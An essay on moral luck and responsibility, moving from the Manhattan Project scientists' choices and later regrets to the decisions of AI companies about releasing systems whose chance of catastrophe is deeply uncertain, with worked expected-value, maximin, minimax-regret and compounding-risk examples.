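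Rotblat was not harsh about those who stayed. He thought war makes people abandon their moral values, and forty years later he still couldn't guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation. In *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1960), the American Institute of Physics' transcript of a magazine interview, Oppenheimer recalled another man with scruples, who had begged on principle not to come to Los Alamos but was in uniform and had to go. That man became the laboratory's next director and still held the job when Oppenheimer told the story.

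### Objections before Hiroshima

Franck's committee finished its report on 11 June 1945. It proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States could then say that it had such a weapon, had not used it, and was ready to give it up under international control. If the United Nations and the American public approved, the United States might later use the bomb against Japan, perhaps after an ultimatum.

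The Franck Report argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would be unwise even if no international agreement to control nuclear weapons was possible. It expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the bomb was first demonstrated, so the United States would do better to delay the start of the race while building up its lead. The report estimated that other nations might take three or four years to overcome America's existing head start, and eight to ten to draw level if America kept working intensively on the bomb. It also doubted that the first few bombs would break Japan's will to fight, since ordinary bombing had already burned its main cities.

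The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and an arms race followed. Japan surrendered within days of the second bombing, although historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed. If we judged the committee by results, we might credit it for one forecast and fault it for the other. Its reasoning is a better basis for judging its advice. The committee considered both an optimistic and a pessimistic view of international control and explained why each supported delay. Its argument about the war itself is weaker, because the committee mentioned the American lives that a quick victory might save without estimating how many.

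Five days later, a panel of senior scientists that included Oppenheimer, Fermi and Compton gave different advice. According to Famous Trials' *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (1945), they wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the weapon before it was used, but they also recognised an obligation to use it to save American lives. The disagreement shows that people with much of the same technical knowledge could see an alternative at the time, so critics of the bombing don't need hindsight to suggest one.

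The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped to launch the American project, then organised a petition to President Truman. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused to surrender. They accepted that the United States might then be forced to use the bomb. They dated the petition 17 July, the day after the Trinity test, but it never reached Truman, according to Nautilus.

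Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, explained to colleagues why they should sign the petition even if it achieved nothing. Many of them, he wrote, thought individual Germans shared the guilt for their country's acts because they hadn't protested. The defense that protest would have been useless hardly seemed acceptable to him, even though those Germans would have risked their lives or liberty by speaking. American scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. His argument makes blame depend on what people do with the choices they have, so the petition's failure does not lessen the credit its signers deserve.

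### What Oppenheimer blamed himself for

Oppenheimer didn't sign, but he is the scientist most people associate with guilt about the bomb, mainly because of what he said afterward. Business Insider, citing his biographer Kai Bird, reports that he told Truman he felt he had blood on his hands. He also wrote that "the physicists have known sin," which Time reported as a frank admission of science's guilt.

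The sentence is less clear in context. In *Physics in the Contemporary World*, Oppenheimer (1948) was explaining why the bomb troubled physicists more than radar did, although he thought radar had done more to decide the war. The physics behind the bomb had come straight from their laboratories and journals, and they felt "a peculiarly intimate responsibility" for suggesting it, supporting it and making it work. He also thought that the way the United States used the bomb had shown the evil of modern war, but he didn't say which decision had been wrong.

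He was more specific in 1960, when he said that he and his colleagues had been "prisoners of the view" that Japan wouldn't surrender without an invasion or something like it. They didn't know that Japan had tried to negotiate through the Soviet Union, or that its cabinet was closely divided between war and peace. According to the American Institute of Physics transcript, had he known this, he would have wanted at least a much clearer warning, and he thought he would have tried for a negotiated peace without the bomb. He also suggested that the government could have emptied an industrial area and demonstrated the bomb there.

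Those regrets depend on facts he learned later, so they don't show that he was blameworthy in 1945. But he also criticized the decision in a way that relies only on what was known at the time. Even if everything the Allies wrongly believed about Japan had been true, he said, they should have made clear that something new was coming and given a warning precise enough for people to leave the target areas. Nobody evacuated Hiroshima, and an all-clear sounded just before the bomb exploded. Oppenheimer pointed out, however, that the decision had never belonged to the scientists.

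In a 1965 CBS News interview (*Watch Oppenheimer discuss use of the atomic bomb in 1965 interview*), Oppenheimer said that the decision-makers had acted in good faith and "on the best evidence that they then had." He wasn't confident that a better course had been open, but he thought that people who had helped to kill over 100,000 others shouldn't have entirely easy consciences. This resembles agent-regret, which doesn't imply fault. However, he also spoke of scientists' "sin of pride" in setting out to change history, which does imply fault.

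In September 1960, a reporter in Tokyo asked Oppenheimer about his feelings. He said that coming to Japan hadn't changed his anguish about his part in the bomb, nor made him fully regret the technical success. Japan Today's *J Robert Oppenheimer father of the atomic bomb visits post war Japan* records him adding that he did feel bad, but no worse that night than the night before. That seems reasonable, since the visit had taught him nothing new about what he did in 1945. His later remorse may have been sincere, but an objection before Hiroshima would have been better evidence of how carefully he chose.

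### Why failure earned the German scientists credit

From July 1945 to January 1946, the Allies held ten German physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. The physicists heard about Hiroshima on 6 August. Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission in 1938, was shattered and said he felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths. At dinner, somebody asked who was to blame, and a voice answered, "Hahn is to blame." Hahn had made his discovery before the war and had not worked on a bomb. If we judge people by their choices, his discovery is a poor reason to blame him. Yet he seems to have suffered far more over it than some of his colleagues did over their own work.

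The others had to explain why they had failed. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a young physicist close to Heisenberg, gave several explanations in one evening. At dinner, he said they wouldn't have succeeded during the war at the rate they were going. Later he said the physicists hadn't wanted to succeed "on principle", and would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Later still, he said that with an earlier start they might have had the luck to finish in the winter of 1944–45.

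His colleagues didn't all accept the second explanation. Hahn said he didn't believe it, although he was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge called it absurd, saying it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of everyone. Bagge recalled a meeting in September 1939 at which the physicist Hans Geiger had said that if there was the slightest chance of making a bomb, "it must be done." Weizsäcker replied that half of those present had been against it. Paul Harteck blamed the failure on a lack of staff and money. Heisenberg said they wouldn't have had the moral courage in 1942 to ask for 120,000 workers, but that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be working on a reactor and not a bomb.

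The next day, according to German History in Documents and Images, Weizsäcker predicted that history would record that the Germans had peacefully developed a working reactor under Hitler, while the Americans and the English developed "this ghastly weapon of war." But no German reactor ever sustained a chain reaction, while Fermi's team had achieved one in Chicago in December 1942. The German work was not innocently peaceful either. Walther Gerlach, who directed it at the end of the war, had told Nazi officials that a politician who possessed such a reactor could achieve anything he wanted.

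The journalist Robert Jungk popularized a similar contrast in his 1956 book *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, which suggested that conscience had held the German physicists back. He later regretted helping to spread that story. Niels Bohr read the book and drafted several letters to Heisenberg that he never sent. In them he wrote that Heisenberg's 1941 visit to occupied Copenhagen had given him the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons under Heisenberg's leadership. Bohr's family released the drafts in 2002. Bohr was also writing from memory many years later, but he had less reason than Heisenberg to embellish the story.

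Historians have been sceptical too. The New York Review of Books warned that testimony the Germans wrote well after the war could have been self-serving. Mark Walker, a historian of German physics, has argued that officials decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. If he is right, most of the physicists were lucky in their circumstances. They never had to decide whether to give Hitler a bomb, so they can't claim credit for refusing to.

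Even so, the German scientists' failure to build a bomb could pass for virtue. The Allied scientists couldn't deny what their bombs had done, but the Germans had no victims of an atomic bomb to answer for. A lack of money, a mistake in physics and a reluctance to help Hitler could each have produced the same result. Rosebury's would-be murderer who misses partly on purpose is in a similar position, because only he can say how hard he tried, and he may not be sure himself.

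Germany's failure to build a bomb is only weak evidence that its team was reluctant, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an eager team with Germany's resources had a 95% chance of failing before the war ended, and a reluctant team had a 99% chance. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of team equally likely should be only 51% confident after the failure that the team was reluctant (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95)). Letters and meeting minutes from the time would be much stronger evidence.

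Oppenheimer recalled that before the Trinity test he thought it would be fine if the test failed in a way that proved nobody could build a bomb, but he dreaded a failure that showed only that his own team had made mistakes. The Germans failed in the second way, and some of them were plainly upset about it. Gerlach went to his room and sobbed, and he said yes when asked whether he was upset because the Americans had done it better.

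The German scientists also recognised how much their reputations depended on events. Gerlach said that if Germany had had a weapon that won the war, "then Germany would have been in the right." This is a plausible prediction of what people in a victorious Germany would have said, but victory wouldn't have made the Nazi cause just. Heisenberg thought that if he and his colleagues had made and dropped an atomic bomb, the Allies would certainly have executed them as war criminals. He also gave a reason to judge the two sides differently regardless of who succeeded, which was that the Allied scientists had considered Hitler a criminal. If that matters, it counts against any German scientist who willingly worked for Hitler's victory, even though the work failed.

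### Eighty years of American opinion

Opinion polls are about the bombing itself, so they measure only indirectly how much people blame the scientists. In August 1945, 85% of Americans polled by Gallup approved of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities. Al Jazeera's *Public opinion is split as US marks 80th anniversary of Hiroshima bombing* (2025) quotes Eileen Yam of Pew describing a steady decline since then in the share who think the bombings were justified.

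Pew asked a slightly different question, whether the use of the bomb was justified. People relieved by victory might approve of a policy without having considered whether it was justified. In 2015, 56% said the use of the bomb was justified and 34% said it wasn't. In June 2025, the figures were 35% and 31%, with a third not sure. But *New Poll Finds More Americans Question Atomic Bombings of 1945* quotes Pew's caution that only the 2025 survey explicitly offered "not sure" as an answer.

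The share who called the bombings unjustified also fell, by three points. Among people who took a side, the share who thought the bombings were justified fell from 62% (56 out of 90) to 53% (35 out of 66). That decline is much smaller than the drop from 56% to 35% among all respondents. The new option may also have drawn more people from one side than from the other.

Age explains part of the longer trend. Beyond Nuclear's *Americans still justify Hiroshima/Nagaski bombings* (2025) reports that among people aged 30 to 49, more thought the bombings unjustified (34%) than justified (29%). Few people now alive expected a son or husband to be sent to invade Japan. Japan has also become an ally, and Americans have had decades to learn what radiation did to survivors.

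Some of these changes are better reasons than others for revising a verdict. Historians have learned more about what Truman's advisers knew of Japan's attempts to negotiate, which bears directly on how well they chose. If people now give more weight to the lives of enemy civilians, their standard has changed, perhaps for the better, and they can apply it to evidence that was available in 1945. But the scientists and officials deserve criticism for the later arms race only so far as they could have foreseen it, and they could have, because Franck's committee had warned them. Americans' later friendship with Japan can't make them more blameworthy for the bombing.

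### Does the absence of nuclear war vindicate the makers?

For a month or two after Trinity, people at Los Alamos drank to the slogan "that there would be no more wars." Oppenheimer told an interviewer in 1960 that he had shared that hope. Since Nagasaki there have been many wars, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in one, and the great powers have not fought another world war. If the bomb helped keep that peace, its makers could claim a success that at least some of them had hoped for.

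On the night of Hiroshima, Weizsäcker predicted that peace would last until the Russians had the bomb, and "then there is bound to be war." His forecast was wrong, but the risk may still have been high. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% each year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 92%. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should now be about 67% confident in the lower one. Eighty years without nuclear war is some evidence that the danger was small, but it is also compatible with a risk that nobody should have accepted.

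Near misses provide more direct evidence. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov couldn't have ordered a retaliation, and his superiors might have decided against one if he had passed the warning on. But tensions were high that year and there were only minutes to decide, so a good deal depended on the judgment of the officer who happened to be on duty.

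The makers of the bomb had no control over who would be on duty in 1983. If another officer had reported an attack and a war had followed, few survivors would say the bomb had made the world safer, even though the scientists' decisions in the 1940s would have been the same. Oppenheimer (1953), in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, wondered how the bomb would appear in the light of history, "if indeed there is to be history." By 1960 he still wouldn't predict the verdict, and said that "the bottom may fall out of everything at any time."

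Peace might vindicate the makers more convincingly if they had good reasons in 1945 to expect it. Some of them thought the bomb would make world wars too dangerous to fight. Franck's committee thought the opposite was at least as likely unless governments agreed to control it. Nobody had seen two hostile countries with nuclear weapons, so the hopeful scientists were guessing. They may have guessed correctly, but peace between other countries forty years later can't show that Rotblat was right to build a bomb for his narrower purpose, which was to deter Hitler.

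### Altman and Oppenheimer

Journalists have repeatedly compared Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with Oppenheimer. At a lunch in New York in December 2025, somebody asked Altman whether he felt like Oppenheimer. According to the *Cyprus Mail*, he said that AI would transform human history over a long period and that he felt the weight of responsibility. When the editor of *Vanity Fair* brought up Oppenheimer in October 2026, Altman said he didn't want to show "false modesty" but that inventing AI had been a collective effort by a fairly small number of brilliant scientists and engineers who "did something amazing."

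The second answer in particular is about how much credit to give and to whom. Neither answer explains whether the risk was justified. In the same interview, the editor asked Altman whether he would press a button that paused his company and all its competitors until AI was safe. According to Mint, he replied that such discussions would first need "things like antitrust exemptions." That may be a real legal obstacle, but he could have mentioned it and still answered the question.

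Altman can't plead ignorance of the danger, though Hinton can for much of his career. Common Dreams quotes Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He may have been joking, but he co-founded OpenAI a few months later.

The columnist in Mint thinks the comparison with Oppenheimer fails. The American government started the Manhattan Project, oversaw it, understood the science and controlled the technology afterward. Private companies started AI and paid for it, and nobody representing the public supervised them. The bomb's makers were also trying to end a war that was killing millions, whereas no such emergency forces AI companies to hurry.

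Those differences make the builders of AI more responsible than the bomb's makers. Oppenheimer could say that the decision to drop the bomb wasn't his, while Altman and his colleagues decide when to release their own systems. Security officers silenced Rotblat when he left, but Coxon could say publicly why he had quit Anthropic. AI builders also have a personal financial stake in going ahead, which few of the bomb's makers had. Common Dreams puts the holdings of Anthropic's founders and employees at $433 billion after the company's first day of trading.

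The makers of the bomb also differ from AI builders in that they set out to build a weapon, which killed people because it worked. An AI catastrophe of the kind Hubinger fears would happen because the builders had failed to make their system safe. The German physicists may have saved lives by failing to build a bomb, but an AI company's failure could kill people. Hiroshima is therefore not equivalent to an AI accident, and Oppenheimer's guilt is not a sound basis for predicting how AI builders will feel.

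Common Dreams accepts that the dangers of AI are in some ways unprecedented but argues that many of the differences from past dangers are overstated, and it concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence. The project's history doesn't support that conclusion very well. Rotblat left, Franck's committee proposed an alternative and seventy people signed Szilard's petition, but none of it stopped the bombing. The scientists could still choose whether to take part and whether to object, and that is enough to make them answerable for those choices, even if they couldn't change the result.

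The fear of a rival is the closest parallel. Nautilus likens the race between American and Chinese AI developers to the race the Allies thought they were running against Germany. Today's builders have better evidence of a race than Rotblat had in 1944, because their competitors release systems that anyone can test. But Carlsmith and Karnofsky rest much of their case for working at Anthropic on what competitors would otherwise do. Like Rotblat, people who accept that argument have to keep checking whether it still holds. They should also be able to say what they would do if their main rivals stopped.

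The scientists who wanted to find out whether the bomb worked before debating its use made a mistake that AI builders could easily repeat. Waiting seemed sensible, but the government had been planning to use the bomb for months, and the successful test left only three weeks for debate before Hiroshima.

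## Deciding when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

AI builders have to decide whether to release a system without knowing how the release will turn out. They need a standard for making the right choice that they can apply before they know the outcome, and a way to apply it when experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

### A doctor with three drugs

Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, discusses a case by Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Jackson thinks it is clear that she should prescribe drug A.

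Suppose drug B is the cure. Prescribing it would then be right in the fact-relative sense, but prescribing drug A is right in the evidence-relative sense. The doctor knows beforehand that A isn't the best choice given all the facts, since either B or C must be better, but she should still prescribe it. Nobody in her position can follow the fact-relative standard, because that would require knowing which drug is the cure.

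People who judge Jill later can use either standard. If she discovers that John's blood type made drug B the cure, she might say that B would have been the right drug, while John might say that she was right to play safe. Mason thinks both remarks are natural, because sometimes we want to learn from what happened and sometimes we want to know whether a doctor behaves rationally. If Jill had given John drug B on a hunch and cured him, he would still have good reason to find another doctor.

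Some philosophers disagree with Jackson's verdict. Fred Feldman considers a case with the same structure and holds that the doctor ought to do what would actually be best. Andrić (2013) points out that this view is awkward, because its defenders presumably still want the doctor to choose the safe drug and so have to approve a treatment that is wrong under their own theory.

Derek Parfit added a belief-relative sense, in which an act is wrong if it would be wrong supposing the person's beliefs were true. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, illustrates the difference with a baby and a poisoned sweet. Someone who takes the sweet from the baby purely for fun, not knowing about the poison, acts wrongly relative to their beliefs but saves the baby's life. Someone else notices a label saying that the sweet is poisonous to infants, fails to draw the obvious conclusion,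 and lets the baby eat it. That person does nothing wrong relative to their beliefs, but acts very wrongly relative to the evidence.

A builder who sees worrying test results and still sincerely believes the system is safe resembles the person who ignored the label. Mason's standard would count this as a mistake without requiring perfect rationality. She thinks the right choice depends on what a *reasonable* person in the decider's position would believe, how likely they would consider each outcome, and how they would value it.

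### When experts can't agree on the odds

Jill knows a good deal about her choice, including that exactly one of two drugs will kill, while AI builders know much less about theirs. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* describes deep uncertainty as a situation where experts or stakeholders don't know or can't agree on the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or how to value the possible outcomes. People disagree about all three in the case of AI: how a very capable system might come to act against its makers, how likely that is, and how many cured diseases could outweigh a given risk of extinction.

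Expert estimates don't remove the difficulty. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson notes that experts have made mistakes before, and that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. But people can still act rationally without agreed probabilities, as Smith and Stern (2011) point out about climate policy, where scientists can be sure that the effects would be huge without being able to quantify them.

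An example with invented values shows how much depends on the missing number. Suppose that building a powerful AI system now is worth +100 if it goes well and −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe, while waiting is worth 0. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of building is

100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*.

This is positive only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected value of building | Expected value of waiting | Better choice |
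|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +78 | 0 | Build |
| 10% | −10 | 0 | Wait |
| 50% | −450 | 0 | Wait |

Builders' 2026 estimates fall on both sides of 9%, and none is based on much data. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, warns against betting a lot when slightly different and fairly arbitrary probabilities would reverse the answer. A builder in this example who puts the risk at 8% and feels entitled to go ahead is making that kind of bet.

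The value of −1,000 is just as open to dispute. If a catastrophe were worth −1,000,000, building would be better than waiting only if the probability of catastrophe were below about 0.01%. Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive comes to 8,000 expected deaths, or ten billion if we also count the 10¹⁶ future people that the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the Earth might support. Häggström gives the figure of 8,000 great weight but doesn't think it proves that the risk is forbidden, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

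### Rules that don't use probabilities

One response is to stop using probabilities. Under *maximin*, you choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The worst result of building is −1,000 and the worst result of waiting is 0, so maximin favours waiting. It would still favour waiting if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion, or if a safe system were worth a million, which makes it hard to accept as a general policy. Mason suggests that maximin might be more morally appropriate when the risks fall disproportionately on one person or group.

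*Minimax regret* takes missed benefits into account. For each way the world might be, you work out how much worse each option would be than the best available one, and you choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Waiting leaves you 100 worse off than building if the system would have been safe, and building leaves you 1,000 worse off than waiting if it would have caused a catastrophe, so minimax regret also favours waiting. If a safe system is worth +2,000 instead, waiting could leave you 2,000 worse off, while the largest shortfall from building is still 1,000. Minimax regret then favours building, but maximin still favours waiting.

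Neither rule looks very good by itself, since minimax regret can allow a gamble however likely it is to fail, and maximin can forbid one however likely it is to succeed. A case from the philosopher Holly Smith shows another problem with ignoring probabilities. A doctor, Harry, can choose between three treatments, each of which might cure his patient. He doesn't know the probabilities, but he knows that at worst one treatment would leave the patient without the use of a foot, and either of the others without the use of a hand. Losing the use of a foot seems least bad, but a colleague tells him that this treatment isn't the best choice on the evidence. If she knows the probabilities, Harry would be foolish to rely on the worst cases without asking her about them.

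RAND recommends looking for *robust* policies, which do reasonably well across a wide range of possible futures, and adjusting them as new information arrives. Drug A is robust because it is never a disaster, though it is never the best treatment either. The equivalent for AI might be a less capable system. If such a system is worth +30 and can't cause a catastrophe, it is always better than waiting, and it has a higher expected value than building the dangerous system whenever the chance of catastrophe is above about 6%. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether such an option exists. A less capable system might be a poor substitute, or might help somebody else build the dangerous one.

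Learning more about the risk can also be worth a lot. Suppose a builder thinks the true chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 2% or 50%. The average is 26%, so building immediately has an expected value of −186. If a study could show which number is correct, she could build if it is 2% and wait if it is 50%. That plan has an expected value of 0.5 × 78, or +39, minus the cost of the study. A builder in her position who considers only going ahead or giving up overlooks the better option of studying the risk first.

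### If a rival builds anyway

So far, waiting has been valued at 0, which assumes that the world stays the same if the careful company waits. Carlsmith and Karnofsky defend working at Anthropic partly because they think this assumption is wrong. Suppose that if the careful company waits, a rival will build a similar system with a 15% chance of catastrophe. Waiting is then worth 100 − 1,100 × 0.15, or −65. If the careful company's own system has a 10% chance of catastrophe and would *replace* the rival's, building is worth −10, which makes it the better choice even though both values are negative.

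The answer reverses if the careful company's system would be added to the rival's instead of replacing it. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or 23.5%. If a second safe system brings no extra benefit, building is worth about −159, far worse than waiting. A company that appeals to its rivals' recklessness therefore also has to show that its own work displaces theirs. If its progress makes them hurry, their recklessness counts against building.

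The answers from the rules that ignore probabilities also change. If the company would replace its rival, the worst result is −1,000 whatever it does, so maximin favours neither building nor waiting. Minimax regret also favours neither. The company might build a deadly system when the rival would have built a safe one, or wait while the rival builds a deadly system when the company's own would have been safe, and the regret is 1,100 in both cases. If the company would only add to the rival's risk, minimax regret favours waiting, because in this simplified example a second system never improves the outcome.

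Rivals might also stop if the careful company did. If its system would replace theirs, waiting becomes the better choice when the chance that they would stop too is above about 85%. This threshold is high, but it depends on the other invented numbers. The company can also influence the chance by offering to stop if its rivals do, an option it may overlook if it treats their behaviour as fixed.

### The Faust parameter

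In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter." This is the highest probability of an existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so far as those questions have answers. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02," or 2%. That is more than 6,000 times the limit of three in a million that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton.

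Aaronson had said he would accept a risk of about 2%, and some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. He corrected them in a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, and gave a separate estimate, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured continuing the research with "extreme caution." Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI at the time.

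Häggström doesn't give a number of his own, but he puts the current risk from AI in double-digit percentages, well above what he would accept. His main objection is to using the Faust parameter as a limit for each new model. If Altman could accept a 2% risk for GPT-5, he could presumably accept it again for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and the makers of Claude and Gemini could do the same. Häggström thinks that after a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

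The arithmetic supports him if the risks are independent. The chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82% after ten releases and 49.3% after thirty-five. A catastrophe therefore becomes more likely than not at the thirty-fifth release, although nobody has taken a risk of more than 2% on any single release.

But the releases may not be independent. If the 2% is only doubt about a safety method that every company shares, the total stays at 2% however many models are released. The total is probably somewhere in between. If the shared method has a 1% chance of failing, and each release has its own 1% chance of going wrong for an unrelated reason, the total after thirty-five releases is about 30%. The risk per release might also change over time. If builders learned enough to halve it with each release, starting from 2%, the total would never reach 4%. If each model was more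 capable than the last and builders learned little about controlling it, the total could pass 50% well before the thirty-fifth release.

A long series of risks is thus a serious concern unless there is good reason to think the risks overlap or shrink. Aaronson's 2% seems to make more sense as a limit on the total risk from all releases than as a limit for each one. He was willing to take that chance once in return for the answers to all the great questions, and no single model is likely to provide them. Under a 2% total, thirty-five independent releases could each have a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. The companies would also have to agree on how to divide the total, because otherwise each of them could use all of it.

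Scott Alexander, replying to Aaronson on his blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar objection using a gambler who can guess coin flips correctly 75% of the time. If the gambler bets all his money on every flip, his money grows by an average of 50% per flip, but he has a 76% chance of having nothing after five flips. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula from finance, he should bet half his money each time. Alexander concludes that you should never bet everything you have, even on very good terms. Suppose the world tries ten technologies, each with an even chance of going badly. If they are like nuclear power, a handful of people may die in accidents while everyone else prospers, but if they are like AI, the chance that anyone survives is 1 in 1,024.

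Alexander's example shows a weakness in judging releases one at a time by expected value. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, each release in the earlier example is worth +45, so a company that considered them separately would approve them all. After fourteen independent releases, a catastrophe would be more likely than not. Alexander doesn't treat his advice as absolute, though. He accepts that even the first vaccination had a tiny chance of producing a germ that killed everyone, and he would find a world that never tried to build AI "pretty depressing."

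### Risks that people never agreed to

Taking a risk within one's own Faust parameter may still wrong other people. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who comes to a rising bridge and asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström points out that this driver at least asks permission, while Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his products might endanger.

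Now suppose the driver jumps without asking and lands safely. The passengers lose nothing and arrive early, but they can still complain that he gambled with their lives. This suggests an argument for blaming AI builders that doesn't depend on results. People have a right not to face a grave risk that somebody else chooses for them. Releasing a dangerous AI system exposes everyone to such a risk, and hardly anyone has agreed to it. The release therefore wrongs people even if nobody is hurt. If this is correct, both companies in the running example wronged the whole world at the moment of release.

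The taxi passengers seem to have grounds for complaint even if they were never harmed, because the driver took a decision that belonged to them. The argument is harder to defend for small risks. As the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* observes, society would be impossible if a ban on causing some harm also banned every action that made the harm slightly more likely, because nobody could drive a car. The entry suggests that a right might stop applying when the probability of harm is low enough. Under deep uncertainty, however, people will disagree about whether a release's risk is below that limit.

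Hansson identifies another problem with requiring consent. A patient can stop an operation by refusing it, but if everyone could refuse a project that affects millions of people, one person could stop it, and hardly any such project would go ahead. Häggström quotes Hansson's view that anything weaker than an individual veto shouldn't count as informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out." Häggström accepts that the medical model doesn't fit large engineering projects, and that giving everyone a veto would have prevented much of the progress that made people richer.

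We can reject universal vetoes without letting companies do as they like. Hansson holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risks, meaning one that stronger considerations can override. Driving may be justified despite this right because the risk is small and most people both impose it and gain from it. A 5% chance of mass death is far larger, and a few companies impose it on billions of people who have no comparable power over them.

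Häggström's alternative is collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025, he thought no country had held such an election. Such an election would give a government far better authority to accept the risk than a company has. But American voters can't consent on behalf of people in Bangladesh, and a majority can't simply waive the rights of those who voted against it.

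Builders can also reply that nobody consented to delay. If a future AI system would cure a disease, people will die of it while the company waits. Alexander opposes racing ahead but accepts that excessive caution has killed people before. He thinks ethics boards set up to prevent a handful of deaths from unethical research have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by delaying good research. Aaronson asks what right anyone has to take generative AI away now from people who have seen what it can do.

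This is a good reason to count the harm of waiting, but it supports building only if that harm is large compared with the danger. Suppose that waiting is worth −20 instead of 0 because of the people who die in the meantime. The highest risk at which building is the better choice then rises from about 9% to about 11%. People can also end a delay when they learn more, unlike a catastrophe. Still, a person who dies of cancer during a pause has a strong complaint, and a pause that achieved nothing would be hard to justify to them.

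Aaronson's favourite example of harmful caution is the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. He argues that it forced the world to burn more fossil fuel and so helped cause climate change. He is partly judging the activists by results, as he half admits when he adds that they would turn out to have saved civilisation if global warming prevented an ice age. One of his readers replied that the activists probably expected oil to run out soon anyway. Aaronson's better criticism is that he has never read of any activist having the slightest doubt. Certainty was a mistake on the evidence they had, whatever the climate did later, and AI's builders and opponents can both make the same mistake now.

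### Choosing so as never to blame yourself

Perhaps builders who can't settle the probability of catastrophe could instead make a choice they can later defend to themselves. John Rawls gave similar advice in *A Theory of Justice*, writing that a rational person always acts "so that he need never blame himself no matter how things finally transpire." He accepted that nobody can be sure of finding the best option, but held that people who think as carefully as their knowledge allows will have nothing to reproach themselves for if things go badly.

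Jill follows this advice when she prescribes drug A. The self-reproach Rawls means is different from the regret in minimax regret, which is only a difference between results. A builder who waited, with good reason, might later learn that her system would have been safe. She would have missed a benefit of 100 but would have no reason to blame herself.

A builder also can't satisfy Rawls's rule just by being certain that she will never reproach herself. She might be certain of this if she expects either success, which would please her, or human extinction, which would kill her. But Rawls asks whether she would *need* to reproach herself, and if the gamble was reckless, she has reason to, even if she won't be alive to do it.

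Rawls's rule relies on a comparison between a person's duty to their future self and a duty to somebody else, as if each of us held our own future in trust. Williams objected that a trustee has to be cautious. If we take the comparison seriously, people must be very careful with their own lives, because they hold almost everything they have in trust. Yet Rawls seems to have thought the rule left open how bold or conservative a person's plans should be.

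Williams's deeper objection is that your choice helps shape the later self who will judge it. Rawls leaves this out when he treats a life like a rectangle that you see all at once and fill in as well as you can. What you do changes what you later want and value, so you may look back with standards that you don't share now and can't know beforehand. Gauguin therefore can't decide whether to leave by asking whether he will regret it.

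The objection applies to many people who build AI. Someone who spends ten years at an AI company may come to care about the work so much that she can't imagine condemning it. If she resigned in protest, she might become equally unable to imagine approving of it. Neither later self would judge her decision neutrally. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson asked whether he might be making "the greatest mistake of my life" by not signing a letter calling for a six-month pause. He couldn't see why a story in which the next models killed everyone was vastly more likely than one in which they saved the world. He couldn't settle the question by consulting his future self, because the decision would help to shape that self.

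Builders can keep much of Rawls's advice by asking whether the people they endanger could reasonably blame them, given what everyone can know before the release. Those people haven't staked their careers on the project, so its success matters less to how they see themselves than it does for the builders. They aren't perfectly neutral either, since some are ill and desperate for a cure while others fear for their jobs. But they can give their views now, whereas a builder can only imagine what her later self would think.

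### Whether moral luck should affect the decision

Suppose a builder becomes convinced that results affect how blameworthy people are. This seems to give her little reason to choose differently, because she has learned nothing about her system and the possible deaths were already the main reason not to release it. The extra blame she would deserve is a concern about herself, and it matters much less than the harm to other people. It would be very odd for her to be undeterred by a 5% chance of a million deaths but deterred by the thought of her own moral record.

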